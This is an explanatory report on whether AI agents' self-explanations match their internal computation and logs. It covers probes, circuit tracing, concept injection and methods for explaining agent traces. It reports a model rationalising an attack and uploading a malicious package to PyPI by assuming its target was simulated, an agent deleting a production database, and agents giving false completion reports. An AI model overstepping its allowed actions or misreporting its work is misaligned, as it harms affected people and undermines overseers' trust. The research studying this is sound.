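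The model's answer about harm was correct, and any reader of the summary could have given it, but it was a poor guide to what the model would do. An official who had heard only the answer would have predicted that the agent would stop. Simulatability tests measure this same failure, but here a mistaken prediction could have let an attack go ahead.

When Mythos 5 did justify the attack, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI never found it wrongly arguing that a target was real. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in each direction, so AISI interprets the pattern as motivated reasoning, which favours conclusions that let the model finish its task. It found similar inconsistencies in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. AISI cautions that it studied only cybersecurity tests and that written reasoning alone can't establish what drove the model.

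### Questioning an agent at different points

Anthropic used more detailed questioning when it assessed a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The model was meant to attack a fictional company in an isolated test, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human at each one, and recorded the model's answers.

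The model's answers depended heavily on when it was asked. Shortly after it had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of answers. Several hundred actions later, that figure had fallen close to zero, and it was still close to zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the software replaced the earlier session with a summary, which changed the text the model was answering from but nothing in the real world.

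The answers also depended on how the question was asked. An open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a direct question about the internet. The share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Neither figure establishes what the model believed, but an investigator who asks once, in one way, will get only one of several possible answers.

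Pressing the model for consistency sometimes made its answers less informative. When an answer allowed for some chance of harm, the researchers asked the model why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, its next answer dropped that possibility and described the environment as certainly simulated. The model stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After the question, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, though the researchers had given it no new evidence.

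The model had also said that it wouldn't take the step if the target were real. The PocketOS agent made the same kind of claim when it implied that checking first would have stopped it. Anthropic tested this model's claim by adding signs of a real system to the transcript just before the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning text that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned the original route in every run only when researchers inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

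The model's claim was therefore true only when the evidence was unmistakable, not when it was merely strong. Further experiments led Anthropic to suspect that the model continued partly because it was already following that course of action, a cause its explanations had not mentioned. When a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

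In July, before this assessment, Anthropic said publicly that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers still trust reasoning text and follow-up answers more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting them. Investigators therefore have a reason to keep asking models for explanations, provided they vary the questions and re-run the session to test the answers. An agency can do the same in Novak's case if it has kept the full session and can still run the same version of the model. It should put each question to a fresh copy of the session, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

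## Tests that look inside the model

Some influences on a model's answer don't appear in its text. For example, Young found no words related to the hint in some hinted answers. Researchers with access to the model itself can measure what happens inside it while it works and compare that with the reason it gives.

### What there is to measure

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, or internal activity. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, has a list of 5,120 numbers for every token at every layer. The weights stay the same from one session to the next, but the activations depend on the text in the context.

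Nobody decides in advance what the numbers will mean, because models learn their own strategies during training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have three main ways of comparing the model's internal activity with a stated reason. The table applies them to the version of Ms Novak's case in which an old note about an undeclared partner tips the agent towards refusal.

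| Method | What researchers do | What they could learn about the note |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to recognise something in the activations | Whether the activations contained a suspicion about a partner when the agent drafted the refusal |
| Circuit tracing | Work out which internal components raised the probability of an output | Whether activity linked to the note contributed to the word "refuse" |
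| Intervention | Change the activations directly and watch what the model writes | Whether the refusal, or the agent's explanation of it, changes when they suppress the suspicion |

Most probes are just weighted sums. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe's estimate is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With activations of only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, weights of $(1, -1)$ and a constant of $-1$, the sum is 1 and the probability is 73%. To build a probe for Novak's case, researchers would run the agent on several hundred files, half of them with a suspicious note, and adjust the weights until the probe could tell the two groups apart.

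A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the agent used it. The agent has read the note, so its activations would probably reflect the note even if the note made no difference to the decision. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. To show that the suspicion contributed to the refusal, researchers would have to change the suspicion and see whether the decision changed.

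### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal activity comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

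The researchers had already traced how the model does such sums. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

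1. Run the prompt through the substitute, with correction terms wherever its activity differs from the original model's.
2. Work backwards from the output to calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features.
3. Discard the features that contributed little, and group the rest by meaning.
4. Suppress or replace some of these groups in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

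The diagram for 36 + 59 contained two parallel routes. One was approximate, where features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit. One number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum had to end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers traced the answer in the conversation where Claude was asked to explain itself, they found the same features, not the method it described.

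The researchers also had evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it found the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately developed its own method of adding during training.

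This example covers one kind of problem in one model, so it does not prove that models' explanations are usually false. The researchers present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a representative sample. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

In another case from the same paper, tracing supported the model's stated reason. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. The prompt did not contain the word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite,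 a symptom of another condition it had represented.

The explanation of the sum would also satisfy most people who need one. Carrying the 1 gives the right total for any two numbers, so someone who believed the explanation would correctly predict the model's answer to every other sum it got right. Novak has no reason to care which method the agent used to add €600 to €1,450 unless that method fails on certain sums, in which case an explanation that described the schoolbook method would hide the source of the error.

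### When a model settles on its answer

Probes can also test whether the reasoning text keeps up with the model's internal activity. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from partial reasoning text. At each point in the text they compared three predictions:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far. An ordinary probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that learned which tokens to give the most weight.
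- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied that there wasn't one yet.

If the probe can identify the answer long before a reader can, the model is writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, and they measured it by comparing how fast the reader's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rose over the course of the text. If the reader's accuracy rises from 25% to 95% while the probe's rises from 85% to 95%, the reader has gained 70 percentage points and the probe 10, which gives a score of roughly 0.6. A score near zero means that the answer became clear from the text about as fast as it did from the model's internal activity.

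| Model | Mostly recall questions (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. On one recall question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely moved.

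On harder questions the text was much more informative, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking, were also about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not confident throughout. But these signs did not reliably appear close to shifts in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to tell when the model changed its mind.

The model can still change its answer after the probe becomes confident. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one answer, but the model changed its answer after its reasoning took into account that the question concerned a newer version of the language. The evidence is stronger that much of the text was unnecessary. On the recall questions, stopping when the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. A company that stopped its model early to save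 money would also shorten the record available to investigators.

If the housing agency ran such a test on Novak's file and could predict the refusal before the agent had added up her payments, the agency would have reason to doubt that the calculation decided the case. The probe would not identify what did decide it. These experiments also used multiple-choice questions, and an agent that gathers information through tools may reach its decision differently.

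### Detecting false completion reports

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect false final reports while an agent is still working. It defines "completion unfaithfulness" as a report that claims or strongly implies success when the record of the agent's actions does not support it. This formal definition is almost the same as the one Guo and colleagues used for "upward deception", but Xu, Song and colleagues chose their term because a transcript can't establish intent.

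Xu and colleagues ran three small open models on tasks that were impossible as specified, such as summarising a document that did not exist, and on similar tasks that were possible. After excluding runs they could not judge, they had 3,210, of which 940 ended in an unfaithful report. From each run they took the activations at the last token of the model's input at every step, and combined them into one list:

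$$z = [\,h_1;\ \text{wmean}(h_{T-k}, \ldots, h_{T-1});\ h_T\,]$$

The first part, $h_1$, comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task. The last part, $h_T$, comes from the step that produces the report. The middle part is a weighted average of the $k$ steps before the report, with later steps counting for more. With $k = 3$, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. A probe then estimates from $z$ how likely the report is to be unfaithful.

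Xu and colleagues compared this probe with two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which read the final report alone or with some or all of the transcript. The table gives the best judge result on each measure. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfaithful reports caught. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one.

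| Agent model | F1: probe | F1: best judge | AUC: probe | AUC: best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.934 | 0.838 |

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of task. Newer judges might also do better. In a separate check, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that the tasks were impossible and asked it only whether the agent had admitted this. Its answers matched those of human annotators in 96.6% of 584 cases. When a log can establish that the agent failed, reading the report may therefore be more reliable than reading the activations.

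False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. For Qwen3-14B, the probe caught 87.5% of unfaithful reports, and 73% of its alarms were correct. Given the mix of reports in the data, this implies it wrongly flagged about 14% of the faithful ones. If only 20 of an agency's 1,000 reports were unfaithful, a probe with the same error rates would catch 17 or 18 of them but also flag about 140 faithful ones, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

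The probe has the advantage of running before the user receives the report. When its risk estimate exceeded 50%, MCAIR prompted the agent to check its claims against the evidence it had obtained. On impossible tasks where the prompt included an instruction not to give up, this reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's reports that were unfaithful from 80.9% to 19.7%. The average reduction across two models and three prompts was 40.6 percentage points. The researchers did not test this correction on the possible tasks, so it is unclear how often a false alarm would make an agent disown work it had done properly.

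The probes missed some failures. In one task, an agent had to find the last ingredient of the "Alchemist's Stone" in a presentation that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe's risk estimate was 0.04%. Probes also transferred poorly to some new kinds of work. The probe for Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on web research tasks when it was trained without labelled examples of them, though a small set of examples raised its AUC to 0.859. Xu and colleagues say that each model needs its own probe, and that they did not test agents trained to evade a probe.

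### Planting a concept and asking about it

To find out whether a self-explanation draws on a model's internal state, researchers can change that state and see whether the explanation changes too. Jack Lindsey, who also led the addition study, did this at Anthropic in October 2025. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the technique concept injection:

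1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average of its activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength, which Lindsey found by trying many. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, since after that it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

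Several controls rule out simpler explanations. In 100 trials without an injection, the regular Claude models never claimed to detect one. The injected patterns did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. The model might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it mention the word the injection pushed it towards. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

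In another experiment, closer to what an investigator would ask, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, which contradicts Sarkar's claim that a model has no access to the process behind its previous output. But the model also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so an agent could be right that it had intended an action but wrong about why.

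There are good reasons not to rely on this ability. Even under the best conditions, the model failed the test on four in five injections. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Injected patterns are also artificial, so a model that notices one may not notice an ordinary influence such as a caseworker's note. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept, but not the rest of what it wrote about its experience.

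Later work has confirmed part of the result and shown its limits. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. The ability came mainly from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. These models often detected that something was wrong without being able to identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If the same applies to ordinary influences, Novak's agent might be able to report that something about her file had affected it, but it would be guessing if it named the note.

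### Models that describe internal activity

Researchers can train another model to read an agent's activations and describe them in words, instead of relying on the agent to examine itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model they want to study to accept activations along with a written question. The training uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations.

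Researchers tested these explainers on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The explainer named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, where a model followed hidden encoded instructions, the explainer scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Methods that used only the model's text did at least as well as the explainer on one of the three kinds of secret.

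Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers often give wrong answers and that nobody has trained them to express uncertainty, so a confident tone is little evidence that an answer is correct. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the original training data and proposes feeding activations from several layers into the explainer at once.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The method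 could help a regulator who doesn't know what to look for, because a description might mention a cause nobody had suspected.

All these descriptions are accounts by another system, and they can be plausible and wrong like any other. Researchers check them in several ways.

| Check | How it works | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret | Train a model to hide something, then see whether the description reveals it | Whether the method finds causes that nobody planted |
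| Information absent from the text | Ask about facts that the model learned in training but that its input doesn't mention | Whether the model used those facts in its answer |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild the activation from the description | Whether every statement in the description is true |
| Intervention | Change the activation, or part of the input, and see whether the output changes as described | Whether other causes also mattered |

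The second check is needed because an explainer might only recover the words of the input from the activations and then guess, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a name, and had the explainers answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The explainers therefore found some information that was not in the text, but missed most of it.

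Reconstruction is a weaker check than it may appear, because a description could contain enough correct detail to rebuild the activation fairly well and still include a false statement. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, notes that the descriptions do contain false claims and depend on which layer researchers examine. Better evidence comes from specific examples in which Anthropic edited a description and the model's output changed accordingly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, does not call even implausible descriptions false, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing.

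Researchers can test some of a model's explanations of itself by experiment. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to predict, among other things, what happens to an output when researchers replace an activation or remove part of the input. The researchers can then make the change and check the prediction. After training, models explained themselves more accurately than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable.

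Researchers disagree about what this advantage means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that it follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations while a different model must first learn to interpret them. On this view, the advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. That is a fair objection to the term, but an investigator would mostly care whether the explanations are accurate.

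The advantage may also disappear for the kind of question Novak would ask. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Both improved substantially, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. If that holds for larger models, an agency could train an independent model to predict which changes would reverse its agent's decisions, and would lose little by not asking the agent.

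### What a regulator or court could obtain

Every method here except predicting behaviour from examples requires access to the model's activations. An agency that uses a closed model through the provider's service receives only text, so it would depend on the provider to run the tests. A regulator may be able to demand access, since Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when evaluating it. Novak and the court hearing her appeal have no comparable power under the Act. If the agency in her case used an open-weight model, a court-appointed expert could run the tests without the provider's help.

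The expert could reproduce the activations almost exactly by running the same text through the same weights, so the agency would not need a recording of them. It would need to keep the full context, including the raw reasoning text, and the exact version of the model. A summary of the session would not be enough, and a later version of the model could produce different activations. Such tests may already be impossible for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model is unavailable.

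Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues trained an explainer for an 8-billion-weight model in 10 hours of processor time, and one for a 70-billion-weight model in 90 hours on a newer chip. Collecting labelled cases, interpreting the results and ruling out other explanations take much more work.

An expert also has to choose what a probe should detect. In Novak's case, an expert who already thought the caseworker's note might have influenced the decision could re-run the case without it, which would be cheaper and easier for a court to understand. A probe would add evidence about when the suspicion appeared in the agent's activity. The court should ask how often the probe is wrong on housing applications, because MCAIR's near-chance result on unfamiliar web tasks shows that an error rate measured on other work may not apply.

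Internal tests are more useful to a regulator who has thousands of decisions to review and doesn't yet suspect any particular factor. For example, an applicant's nationality might appear repeatedly in descriptions of the agent's activations, in files where it never appears in the reasoning text. That would not establish discrimination, since the descriptions could be wrong or the agent might not have used the information. But the regulator would know which detail to change when re-running the cases.

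## Explanations written for lay readers

The transcript of a long agent session can run to millions of words. Even the short session in Ms Novak's case includes 61 bank transactions, and most applicants would not know what to look for in them. Lay readers therefore need a shorter account, which another AI system often writes. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI analysts that wrote these accounts often adopted the agents' point of view. Researchers are developing methods that tie such accounts more closely to the log, and are testing what people understand from them.

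### Why a course of action is harder to explain than a prediction

Researchers designed most established explanation methods for models that turn one fixed input into one output, $y = f(x)$. Attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. If a simple model refused Novak based on her income, age and household size, the scores might show that income mattered most.

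Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that agents need a different kind of explanation, because an agent's result comes from a whole sequence of actions and observations, which they call a trajectory. Each action affects what the agent can know later. For example, Novak's agent requested only three months of bank statements, when a full year would have made it more obvious that the €600 of holiday pay was a one-off. Attribution scores for the refusal could single out the €600, but not the earlier request that made the mistake more likely.

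Chaduvula and colleagues tried both feature attribution and explanations based on run traces. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the features in a stable order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour tended to go with success, but not reliably what had gone wrong in a particular run. To find that out, the researchers had a judge model check each run's trace against a list of rules, without being told whether the run had succeeded. Agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

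Someone in Novak's position always asks about a particular run and so needs the second kind of explanation. Chaduvula and colleagues also warn that an agent's reasoning text is a self-report. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action and tool result that followed, and pointing out any mismatches.

### Building an explanation from the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a method that does most of its work before it writes a sentence for the reader:

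1. Convert the log to a standard form, in which each step has an action and its results. Keep what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
2. Split the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. For each requirement at each step, record whether the agent treated it as settled. A language model infers this from the agent's next action.
4. Record what evidence the agent had. Internal evidence is what the agent itself wrote, such as notes and tool inputs. External evidence is what came back from its tools. Every entry must point to a place in the log, and a program discards entries with invalid pointers.
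5. Compare what the agent treated as settled with the evidence, and give each requirement a label.
6. Have a language model write the explanation from this structured report, without adding anything that the report does not contain.

There are eight possible labels. The first four describe behaviour that fits the evidence, and the last four describe mismatches.

| Did the agent treat it as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
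|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Suppose the €1,900 limit applies to people who live alone. In Novak's session, the agent then has to confirm that she lives alone, work out which payments are monthly income, and compare the total with the limit.

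| Step | Action and result | Lives alone | Monthly income | Comparison with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the register: one person at the address | Externally grounded | Genuine gap | Genuine gap |
| 2 | Read the bank statements: a salary every month and one payment of €600 | Externally grounded | Ungrounded | Genuine gap |
| 3 | Add 1,450 and 600: €2,050 | Externally grounded | Ungrounded | Externally grounded |
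| 4 | Draft a refusal: "income too high" | No change | No change | No change |

The mistake shows up at step 2. The agent's next action is to add the €600 to her monthly income, so it has treated the question of monthly income as settled. But the statements show the payment only once, and the agent has written nothing to support counting it every month. From this report, the language model might write:

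"The agent confirmed that you live alone and read three months of your bank statements. It counted a €600 payment as monthly income, although the statements show it only once. This brought your income to €2,050, above the €1,900 limit, so the agent drafted a refusal."

Novak could appeal with that.

But the method checks whether the agent had evidence, not whether its answer was correct, so the comparison with the limit gets a good label even though the total is wrong. The "self-grounded" label is riskier. At step 3 the agent entered the €600 under "monthly income", and a lenient model might count that entry as internal evidence. The label would then change from "ungrounded" to "self-grounded", which the method treats as a match, and the explanation might no longer mention the problem. A regulator using such reports should probably treat "self-grounded" as a warning too.

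Good behaviour can also look like a mismatch. In the full session, the agent read Novak's declared income on the form, then checked it against her bank statements. The method could label this "missed external evidence" because the agent did not act on the figure it already had.

### Tests on 548 traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. The questions came from GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. Two of the agents were the researchers' own. One was a ReAct agent, a common type that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The other made a plan, acted on it and reviewed the result. The remaining traces came from TRAIL, a public collection that mostly records an agent's internal reasoning and shows no explicit calls to outside tools.

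A human annotator filled in the structured report for 32 of the traces, which came from 12 questions. The fidelity score is the share of the annotator's entries that the automatic report reproduced correctly. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model to fill in the whole report in a single attempt.

| Agent | Traces checked by hand | Fidelity of the step-by-step method | Fidelity of direct prompting |
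|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The gap is large partly because the scoring is strict. An entry counts as wrong if any part of it, including the label or the cited evidence, differs from the annotator's, so a score of 0.06 doesn't mean that the model misunderstood 94% of what happened. The score on TRAIL may be lower because those traces record little about tools.

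Ratings of the finished explanations are easier to interpret. Human raters gave a positive overall verdict to 97% of the explanations from the full method, but to fewer than a third of those that the model wrote directly from the trace. They judged that 73% of the direct explanations covered the essential information, but rejected 46% as unfaithful, meaning that they disagreed with the trace, not with the computation inside the model. Direct prompting also failed more often on long traces, and it produced no explanation in 20 attempts for 18.1% of the 548 traces, in some cases because the trace was too long for the model's context window.

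A second AI system, used as a judge, missed many of the bad explanations. Of the 23 direct explanations that both a human and the judge rated overall, the human approved 22% and the judge 83%. The judge was much better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the structured report, and it caught 14 of the 16 that humans had rejected.

These results cover only question answering, which the researchers chose because the goals are clear and the requirements relatively easy to check. Housing benefit may be similar, since the rules already list the conditions an applicant must meet. The PocketOS deletion would be harder, because the agent's task was a routine job in the staging environment, and splitting that task into requirements would probably not produce one about leaving the production database alone. An investigator would have to add requirements based on the agent's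 standing rules and the interests of the people it could harm. The human sample was also small, and the raters judged the quality of explanations instead of using them to find mistakes or decide whether to appeal.

### Working back from a claim to its evidence

Another approach helps readers check an existing account. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and builds a graph of its session. The program uses fixed rules to copy trace records from the transcript into the bottom layer of the graph. A language model groups these records into units of work, groups the units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating, and draws labelled links between them. A link can show that a step used, produced or checked a file, or that it supports a claim.

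In Novak's case, an official could start from "Her income is €2,050", follow a link to the calculation, and follow another to the bank statements. The official would see both the €600 and the single transaction behind it. Vineis and colleagues' method starts instead from the requirements of the task, so it may be better at revealing something the agent never established. LEDGER seems more useful to an official or lawyer who already doubts a particular statement.

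Kim, Miao and Liu demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, patched its code and tested it again. In its final status, the agent reported one passing run. LEDGER's graph separated the two stages and showed which test covered which behaviour.

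The LEDGER paper reports no user study, so it isn't clear how much faster or more accurately people can check an agent's work with the tool. The paper also warns that everything LEDGER adds to the trace records is the language model's interpretation and can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The interface therefore keeps the original records available.

Neither method determines which of an agent's many choices a reader should hear about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this from 100 real coding sessions. In the positive cases, the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. A monitoring model is given only the session up to that point and has to identify the decision the user needed to check, along with the evidence for it. Organising the log into a graph by fixed rules, without a language model, helped in most settings, but none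 of the eight monitoring models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure in this test. A summary written by such a model could easily omit the choice its reader would have objected to.

### What an accurate account can leave out

Both methods work from the log, so they can explain only what it records, a limitation that Vineis and colleagues state. This matters most in the variant of Novak's case where the caseworker's note tips the agent towards refusal. The log shows that the agent opened the file containing the note, but no requirement of the task concerns the note. The explanation would report that her income exceeds the limit, which matches the log but omits the real cause. LEDGER's language model might link the note to the refusal, but that would be a guess. Only re-running the case without the note, or a test of the model's internals, could support it.

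The model that writes the explanation can also introduce errors. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured this with programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. One program preferred looking for diamonds, another hoarded items and a third avoided fights. Language models explained the programs' decisions, and the researchers measured the explanations' faithfulness by simulatability, using another model as the predictor.

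| How the explanation was written | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| By a language model with no explanation tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| By a language model free to use explanation tools | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| With each doubtful claim tested before the final version | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The last method splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the program. If the draft says the player made a pickaxe to get iron, the method can remove iron from the game and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe. It drops or rewrites claims that fail the test, and leaves out or hedges claims it can't settle.

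These were game-playing programs, not LLM agents, and 0.46 is still a low score. The least faithful explanations were also as fluent as any.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Suppose an explanation included the agent's reasoning text. Readers would naturally try to work out which sentence led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on primary-school maths problems and found the true dependencies by experiment:

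1. Choose a target sentence in the reasoning text.
2. Remove one earlier sentence and leave everything else in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If its meaning changes, the removed sentence influenced it.

Eighty people with degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence. Participants also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the correct earlier sentence, and could earn a bonus for a high score. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. More education, more experience with AI and more time spent on a question made no significant difference.

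Agreement among participants was also a poor sign that an answer was correct. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was correct only 40% of the time. A panel of officials could therefore agree on how to read a transcript and still be wrong.

One question concerns a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence mentions 60 metres and most readers would look for that one.

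In that example, the maths problem gave the length of each sprint as 60 metres, and it stayed in the model's context throughout. Removing a sentence that repeats the figure would make little difference, because the model could still read it there. Removing the sentence about going step by step changed what the model wrote next, but didn't necessarily change the final answer. The study therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how a model moves from one sentence to the next. It doesn't establish that they are equally bad at finding which facts decided the answer, which matters more to Novak. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only easy maths and two open models. Participants also did much better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen3-32B (20.9%), so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

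Long texts are also hard to read closely. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and poorly structured, and struggled to follow them when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked claims by searching the web instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents by spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as the task went on. All of these people knew software well, and a benefits applicant would probably read less of a transcript than they did.

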